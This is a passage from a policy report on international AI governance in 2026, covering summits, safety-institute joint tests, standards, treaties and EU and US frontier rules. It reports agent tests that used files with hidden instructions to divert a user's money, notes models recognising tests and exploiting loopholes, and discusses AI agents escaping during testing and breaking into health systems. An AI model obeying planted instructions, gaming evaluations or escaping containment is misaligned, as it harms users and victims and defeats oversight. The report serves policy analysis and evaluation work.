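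Readers can fairly question how independent the report is. Britain chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montréal. AISI supplied nine of the fourteen secretariat staff named in the second edition. Bengio founded LawZero, which Canada and Germany are funding, and has long warned of catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers. But the contributors disagree with one another a good deal. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is better understood as a normal technology. Britain's role in the secretariat gives it some influence over how the work is organised, but the writers have full discretion over the content.

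The 2026 edition is narrower than the first, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. It describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in useless rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Its most relevant warning for what happened later that year was that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

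The report's scope is narrower partly because another body now has a similar task. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess opportunities as well as risks every year, according to the United Nations. Bengio's team presents the two as complementary. The UN panel has a broader membership behind it, which addresses one of Carnegie's complaints about the British project. If the panel's reports are good, some governments may question the need for both.

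The United States backed the report's first edition but declined to back the second. The list of countries that nominated advisers still includes China but not the United States. The report continued after the American withdrawal because Britain and Mila could run it with the scientists who were willing to take part, many of them at American universities.

It is harder to show that governments use the *International AI Safety Report*. At Seoul, ten leaders and the EU declared that they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies where appropriate. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home. Australia's industry department publishes the 2026 report on its website and names the Australian on the panel, though the country's seat was still awaiting a nomination in July 2025. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords. This shows that officials know about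 the report and want to be associated with it. But there is no well-known case of a government changing a law because of something in it, and Australia's sudden interest in frontier legislation came after a break-in rather than in response to the report. The report is still useful to a small government with no testers of its own, which gets a careful account of the evidence for free.

### Does hosting bring influence?

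Every host gets attention while the summit lasts. India probably got the most, with about 118 participating countries according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). It also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 students pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly. Britain's summit was much smaller but had the advantage of being the first. South Korea got less attention, partly because it shared the chair with Britain and its leaders' session was virtual. Prime ministers enjoy such attention and it may attract investors, but it fades quickly and does not change what developers do.

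A host controls the agenda only until the next host takes over. Britain made catastrophic risk a subject for heads of government, which was an achievement in 2023. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity without dropping safety, and its ministers' account of severe risks is still the most detailed that the summits have produced. France then changed the focus, and within fifteen months of Bletchley, Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, though it had founded the summit series. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that refusing risked Britain's hard-won credibility on safe AI. India was as free as France to set its own agenda, but it will have no more control over the Geneva summit than Britain had over the Paris one.

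Lasting institutions are the best evidence that hosting can bring influence, and Britain has done better on this measure than the other hosts. AISI is still testing new models, though its access depends on the companies and the US government. The safety report has continued after three British technology secretaries left office. Britain could have set up both without a summit, but the summit gave ministers a deadline and foreign governments a reason to join in.

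South Korea's record is more mixed. The company commitments are named after Seoul, but the companies made them to Britain as well, so South Korea cannot claim all the credit. The network of safety institutes also dates from the Seoul summit, but the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

It is too early to judge India's record on institutions, since its charters and platforms were less than ten months old at the start of December 2026. Britain's AISI had a budget and staff almost from the start, whereas a voluntary platform that governments have only noted needs someone to fund it and keep it up to date. Fortune (2026) reported mixed feelings among those who had hoped the summit would give middle powers more say over AI. If India gains anything lasting from the summit, it may be the data centres.

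None of this gave a host reliable influence over the leading developers, as Britain found when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access.

### What a host can decide without Washington or Beijing

A host can choose the date, guests and subject without anyone's permission. It can announce its own institute, pay for a scientific report and ask companies for promises. It can also get a smaller group to agree to a stronger text, as the leaders at Seoul did without China. Britain made both the safety report and AISI possible by supplying the money and staff, and neither needed a superpower's signature.

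A summit host cannot decide what the superpowers will sign. If it insists on strong language, one or both may refuse, and nearly all frontier developers are based in those two countries. If it softens the text until both can accept it, it may end up with a broad statement like the New Delhi declaration. A broad text may help bring poorer countries into the discussion, but rules on testing probably need a smaller group that is prepared to act.

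Switzerland seems to have noticed that each host starts almost from scratch. At the July announcement in Geneva, the Swiss minister Albert Rosti said his country wanted stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, an annual UN event that already has its own organisation. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is responsible for carrying out the Swiss aims. The event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, a small fraction of what Britain spends on AISI in a year.

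A permanent process would depend on the next hosts keeping to it. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Swiss president said he looks forward to working with the Emirates. Britain will have a separate chance to set an agenda during its G20 presidency in 2027.

Switzerland published its priorities before the September 2026 declaration on mandatory testing and incident reporting. It could still add both subjects to the Geneva programme. But the United States and China did not join the declaration, so Gianotti would have to find wording they could accept or plan for a text without them.

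## How do countries coordinate testing, reporting and standards?

Between summits, officials and engineers from many of the same countries run joint tests, collect reports from companies and draft standards. This work gets much less attention than the summits, but it suits a country without a leading AI company. Such a country can contribute test questions in its own language, or a first draft of a standard, without waiting for the US and China to agree on a declaration.

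### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, planned at Seoul, started work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China and India are not members, although India has its own safety institute. In their mission statement, the members planned to work on research, testing, shared guidance and helping more countries take part (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They did not promise to test any particular model or act on the results.

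Members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that Britain became the network's coordinator and attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably played a part too. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and the Trump administration can more easily support a network about measurement.

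NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute, CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would advocate for American interests in the network. The US government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

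### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. In the 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks for school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the teams knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. They mainly wanted to learn how several institutes could run a test together, so this hardly mattered.

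Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second joint testing exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. They compared results across languages and checked whether an AI model could grade answers as well as a person can.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The United States is not listed as a participant.

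*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two anonymous models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that mistakes could not hurt anyone. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as inventing an identity and using it to apply for an American social security number. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. A model passed if it refused the criminal task, or completed the innocent one without falling into the trap.

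The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, some pass rates reached about 99%.

The low scores are not purely a measure of danger. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task and, in some cases, if it could not operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the innocent tasks. The samples were small as well. For one model in one language, with a pass rate of 46%, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of

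1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percentage points either way, even before any errors in translation or grading. A gap of a few points between two languages therefore means very little.

The grading result is more useful. Evaluators often use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. The two judge models here disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. In one task, the user asked an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judge models classified the request as innocent. An institute that relied on automatic grading would probably have concluded that the agents were safer than they were.

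In the hacking tests, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU changed settings to see which ones affected the score. Doubling the token limit for each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million led to almost no extra successes, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The participants warned that more capable models might need a higher limit, and AISI's own tests of the leading models confirmed this in 2026.

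### The guidance Britain promised

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would publish, at the institutes' July meeting, best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The network completed its first guidance document in time for that meeting, in Seoul. The document is for "third-party evaluators", outside organisations that test models for businesses or governments.

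The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they choose a test. They should check whether the test is still hard enough and whether the model may have seen the answers in training, and compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample. They should grade every model the same way but sometimes vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is.

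This advice is sensible but rather basic. It covers only automated tests that others have already built, and excludes tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. The guidance came out in the same month that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it offered little help with that kind of failure. Members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

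Britain coordinates the network, but the guidance relies heavily on an American document, NIST's AI 800-2. Members without frontier developers have had some influence too. The guidance refers readers to Singapore's testing tools, and Australia's institute contributed to the text, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a companion piece on a question that members had left open in February. Singapore's piece covers testing a whole product in the setting where people will use it, which matters more to a hospital than a model's score on a general test.

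### What members may share about unreleased models

Membership of the network does not give a country early knowledge of unreleased models. The founding statement provided only for sharing results "as appropriate". In February 2026, what to share was still an open question among members, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

Canada's institute has since proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the industry department, ISED. It suggests that evaluators be as open as possible but keep dangerous data and methods of defeating safeguards out of public reports. They could send such findings securely to the developer or to government institutions such as the network's members. The proposal would give the other members findings but no access to the model.

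Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, made a stricter proposal in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). She argued that the British and American institutes should not, by default, give the network access to unreleased models or the results of pre-release tests, because a leak could help rival states and cause companies to lose trust in the institutes. She would still allow sharing with individual trusted allies. The two institutes had already worked that way in 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and gave the company their findings, as NIST reported.

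The network does not protect even its coordinator, Britain's AISI, from losing access to new models. On 11 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its September request to hold new models back from AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The US, also a member of the network, had interrupted AISI's access and then restored it without breaking any network rule.

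### The Hiroshima process

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7. That October the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include assessing risks, reporting incidents and sharing information. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework in which organisations answer standard questions about how they carry out these actions. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

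The first batch of reports came from 19 organisations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the initial round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to report, but that figure may overstate participation because it counts pledges rather than submitted reports.

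Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were in the first round, alongside Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu and some research and educational institutions. The OECD found that many of them were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* reproduces the announcement. The findings rest on the organisations' own accounts, so they are better evidence of which methods exist than of how well anyone uses them.

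A bank comparing suppliers can at least find their answers to the same questions in one place. But a company can describe its incident procedures accurately and still handle an incident badly. OpenAI, for example, filed its report the year before it was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework, simplified for small and medium-sized companies. This will probably increase the number of reports but add few frontier developers.

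The reports could matter more if they counted towards meeting a legal duty, as Anthropic's subsidiary has proposed in Japan. Officials would then have a reason to check the answers.

### From a British code to a European standard

Britain has taken one of its voluntary texts further through technical standards, detailed specifications that companies and buyers can use in any country. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Under its 13 principles, organisations should, among other things, secure their supply chains, test their systems, monitor their systems' behaviour and dispose of data safely.

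The government had planned from the start to take the code to ETSI, a standards organisation based in France with members from around the world. In April 2025 ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, which kept the code's 13 principles and divided them into more detailed provisions. Around the turn of the year, after national standards bodies gave their approval, ETSI made the specification a European Standard, EN 304 223. The national bodies then adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any of their own that conflict with it. Within about a year, a British policy document had become the basis of a standard across Europe, including in EU countries.

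Under one provision relevant to the break-ins of 2026, developers should build their systems in dedicated environments, with technical controls that keep these separate from other systems. A developer that followed this strictly might have contained its agents better. However, the drafters were probably more concerned with protecting models and training data from outsiders than with preventing models from harming outsiders.

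EN 304 223 is still voluntary. Following it does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, because the European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that purpose. A hospital can require it in a contract today. British ministers could also draw on it when they write the detailed rules under the cyber security bill, but that would require a new decision.

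An older British code has gone from advice to law. In October 2018 the government published 13 guidelines on the security of internet-connected consumer products, such as baby monitors. ETSI made them a specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020, and Singapore used the standard in its labelling scheme for such products. Parliament then made three of the requirements compulsory in Britain from April 2024, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords. This took five and a half years, which would be very slow for frontier AI. But the precedent is encouraging, because foreign governments and manufacturers were using the British text well before Parliament made any of it binding.

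Agreement among the global standards organisations tends to be more general. In December 2025, three of them issued a joint statement with four commitments, including one to better understand how standards relate to human rights (ANSI, *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards*, 2025).

### A binding treaty with a gap for companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including Britain, and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was the first international AI treaty written to be legally binding. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and seven other non-members took part in the negotiations. Britain, the United States and the EU signed the treaty the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

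Signing the convention does not oblige a state to carry it out. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it was not in force at the end of 2025.

States that ratify the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People must be able to challenge AI decisions that significantly affect their rights. Governments must also have a system for assessing and reducing risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

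These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can choose between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. A government might argue that its existing consumer and data protection laws are enough, in which case OpenAI or Google would have no new duty. The United States and some other governments outside the EU reportedly pushed for this choice.

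The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security. It exempts research and development too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it would arguably cover an agent that breaks into a health service during training. Even then, the treaty would only require a state that had ratified it to address the risk, and the state could choose how. It sets no fines for developers and creates no court where the health service could sue one.

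### The UN and China's new organisation

Most countries belong to neither the institutes' network nor the G7, but nearly all belong to the UN. A UN resolution in August 2025 created both the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members over American objections. The panel summarises evidence for the dialogue but may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

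China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to *29 Nations Sign Pact Establishing Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026) by Nemko Digital, which sells AI compliance services. The organisation is meant to promote cooperation and global governance standards. It is too early, less than five months after the signing, to judge whether it will write its own rules or mainly help members get Chinese technology and training.

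### Who shapes the texts?

| Channel | What it produces | Legal force | Influence of countries without leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Joint tests and guidance | None | Singapore led the fraud and data-leak tests |
| Hiroshima process | A code and company reports | None | Japan started it |
| ETSI | Technical standards | Only if a law or contract requires them | Britain, a partial exception because of Google DeepMind, wrote the original code |
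| Council of Europe convention | A treaty on human rights and AI | Binding on states that ratify, once it is in force | Many took part, but it is hard to credit one country |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific summaries and meetings | None | Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Nothing substantial yet | Depends on its founding agreement | Unclear, since China proposed it |

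These channels overlap considerably. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both review the evidence on AI risks, and the network's guidance and the ETSI standard both cover testing. A large government can send different people to each meeting, but a small institute may have to choose which to attend. The overlap also lets work continue elsewhere when a superpower objects to one channel. The United States opposed the UN panel but stayed in the institutes' network. China takes part at the UN, though it has no seat in the network.

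Despite this overlap, nobody is responsible for receiving urgent incident reports. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers a company's procedures, and the OECD's separate database of AI incidents relies largely on news stories. On 13 October, around 400 scientists called for an international registry of significant security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

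Countries without frontier developers have had the most influence when they offered a finished draft or did work that others needed. Japan had the G7 presidency and a plan for a code, while Britain brought ETSI a text that already had 13 principles. Kenya, with far fewer resources, wrote ten tasks for the agent tests on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, and contributed the Kiswahili translations. Its tasks became part of the joint dataset, so agents from elsewhere were tested on problems that Kenyan officials had chosen, although Kenya cannot make developers fix any flaws found in the tests.

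## How far do EU and US rules reach other countries?

The safety institutes' guidance and the ETSI standard bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them, but the EU and a few US states have binding rules for frontier developers. These rules can reach other countries directly or indirectly. A company in London or Seoul has to follow EU law if it sells a model in the EU. An American developer may also find it cheaper to run one safety process for the whole world than a separate one for Europe, so customers in Australia may benefit from EU law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this indirect influence the Brussels effect.

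### Selling into the EU

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU, document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

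These basic duties apply even to fairly small models. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a language model probably counts as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a Seoul company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The company therefore has the basic duties, but its model is far below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

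Most AI companies in London build products on someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model counts as its provider only if the adaptation used more than about a third of the original training compute, so few London companies have a provider's duties. Since 2 August 2026, however, transparency rules have required them to tell European users that they are talking to a machine.

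### EU duties for the most capable models

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the additional duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risks specific to the most capable models that could cause harm on a large scale. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks. It must report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

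The details are in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Canada's Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list and must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This resembles the Seoul promise, and the company still judges the risks itself. But under the Code, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, gets the full framework and can ask for the evidence behind it.

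By the time a model goes on sale in the EU, the AI Office should also have a Model Report. It covers the risks, the tests and the safeguards, and explains the choice of outside evaluators or why there were none. The text of the safety chapter (European Commission (2025)) allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim report. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

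- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A company with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

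The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

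### Does the AI Act cover an agent that escapes during testing?

The agent incidents are the first serious test of these powers, and it is not clear that the Act covers them. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Office can act at all. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during a test, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

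Two points help the Commission. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent loose on the internet is arguably in those conditions, even if nobody intended it. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, so the company can reply that Article 55 never applied to this model. The Commission's case is easiest if the agent ran on a model that the company was already selling in Europe.

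The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October and later requested more detail. It wanted to know how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission loses this argument in court, the EU's rules would protect foreign countries mainly from models that are already on sale in Europe.

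### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on their risk assessments and any outside evaluators they used, though the law doesn't require outside testing. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

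Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office is to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law in most respects but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier AI law with the same limit.

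Because the European and Californian rules overlap, a single process for meeting both is attractive. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how one company document could draw on both the EU code and SB 53.

### One model, released everywhere

Suppose an American company with large revenues has signed the EU code and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady rate over 90 days. Training passes the EU threshold on day 3 and the Californian and Korean thresholds on day 30. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the EU threshold. Since it planned the run, it will probably know this before training starts.

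The company then tests the model, finishes its framework and releases the model in every country on the same day. The table lists the company's main duties and what the British, Australian or Japanese government receives.

| What the company must do | Who receives it | What London, Canberra or Tokyo gets |
|---|---|---|
| Notify that the model will cross the EU threshold | European Commission | Nothing at that stage |
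| Publish a safety framework (California) | Everyone | The public text, with any redactions |
| Publish a report on release (California) | Everyone | The public text, with any redactions |
| Test the model and submit a Model Report (EU) | AI Office | A public summary, if the company has to publish one |
| Summarise risks from internal use (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| Report serious incidents in 2 to 15 days (EU) | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities in the EU | Nothing |
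| Report critical safety incidents in 15 days (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing at the time, and later an anonymised annual summary |
| Submit safety results (South Korea, if the ministry decides the model is covered) | Science ministry | Nothing |

None of the three governments receives anything as of right. They can read whatever is public, as a journalist or a competitor can.

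A month after the release, an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital in Leeds and copies staff records, but nobody is hurt. The company would probably have to tell the AI Office within five days, because the code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches does not mention where the victim is. It could argue, however, that the Act is about risks to the EU market, so a break-in confined to Britain falls outside it. As in the Medicare case, the break-in might not be serious enough for California's law, so the company might not have to report it to the state. These laws do not require the company to tell the British government or the hospital.

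The AI Office could perhaps pass the warning on. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality agreement with it. The British or Australian government could ask for such an agreement, which would be much cheaper than building a reporting system, although the Commission would still decide what to share. California's law lets state officials send incident reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

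### Can other countries rely on these rules?

If EU and US rules were enough to govern frontier AI in other countries, Britain would have lost little by delaying its own bill, and Australia and Japan could drop their planned laws.

Bradford argues that a strict market's rules spread when a company can't easily split its product by region. This argument works best for anything a developer does once for all its customers. It fits frontier models quite well, because a company trains each one once, at great expense. If European law leads the developer to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data or guard the model's weights better, a user in Osaka benefits too. The public frameworks also benefit people in other countries, because anyone can read them.

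There is less evidence that the EU caused these practices. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the measures in the EU code. But four of the five had published frameworks before the Commission released the code in July 2025, and xAI had published a draft. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with what leading companies were already doing voluntarily, which is possible only because the code drew on existing practice. The EU may be stopping companies from abandoning these practices, which would be valuable after the retreats of 2026, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences.

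Other parts of the process are easy to split by region. A company can block users by country, turn a feature off in one market or send an incident report to only one regulator. Foreign governments most need the reports about danger, but these stay with regulators in Brussels and Sacramento. The EU code requires companies to publish even a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral signed the code and may have given the AI Office the framework it promised at Seoul, but British officials have no way of knowing whether it did.

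The full reports are confidential for good reason. They could help attackers, as AISI's unpublished results could, and companies would write much blander ones if they expected them to be published. But neither concern is a reason to withhold the reports from a trusted government.

Companies may also release a model elsewhere first. Google opened its Bard chatbot to British users in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing Llama models from the EU. Frontier safety rules didn't apply yet and played no part in either case, but companies could do the same under the AI Act. The full Model Report is due when the model reaches the EU market, so if another country gets the model three months earlier, people there use it for three months before the AI Office has seen the report. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos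 5.1 only to American organisations, so even the EU had no such deadline to enforce.

The laws may also become weaker through decisions in which other governments, such as Japan's, have no vote. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed most rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026), but left the duties on frontier models in place. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the governor signed it only after agreeing amendments that cut the maximum to $1 million. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order can't repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down, or Congress could override it.

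Verification is a problem even inside the EU. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, researchers and campaigners pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. A country that relies on the EU is therefore depending on 36 evaluators in Brussels, who rely heavily on what the companies tell them.

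Other countries can influence the European rules in one small way. Signatories are supposed to base their lists of risks partly on guidance from the international network of safety institutes, if that guidance has official endorsement. Britain, Australia and Japan help write this guidance, so a risk they describe in it could become one that OpenAI has to consider in its reports to Brussels.

Overall, EU and US rules help make the model itself safer for people in other countries, but give those countries little information about it. Australia's planned reporting duty would add something that no foreign law provides, but another rule requiring companies to write a safety framework would add very little.

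### Washington as gatekeeper

The EU can block a model from Europe, but only the US government can stop an American model from being exported at all. The June 2026 US order against Anthropic was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

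Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, and the order blocking foreign access to them arrived that Friday. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any such technique. These claims come from a company that was losing sales, but the government didn't publish its own account. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls without giving a reason. Access began to return on 1 July.

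AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, but Britain still received no exemption.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair statutory process, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for officials to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. A developer could therefore decline this vetting and still receive a compulsory order.

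The administration can also affect what other regulators learn, as its reported request to withhold models from AISI showed. The EU code requires a Model Report without redactions "unless they are required by national security laws" that bind the company. If the US government classified the results of a cyber test, the AI Office might receive a report without its most important findings.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, and companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises to the White House.

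The accord could still help people abroad. If an auditor finds that a company's test environment leaks onto the internet and the company fixes it, the fix protects servers in Australia as well as in the US. But the reported terms give foreign governments no access to the audits and no say in choosing the auditor.

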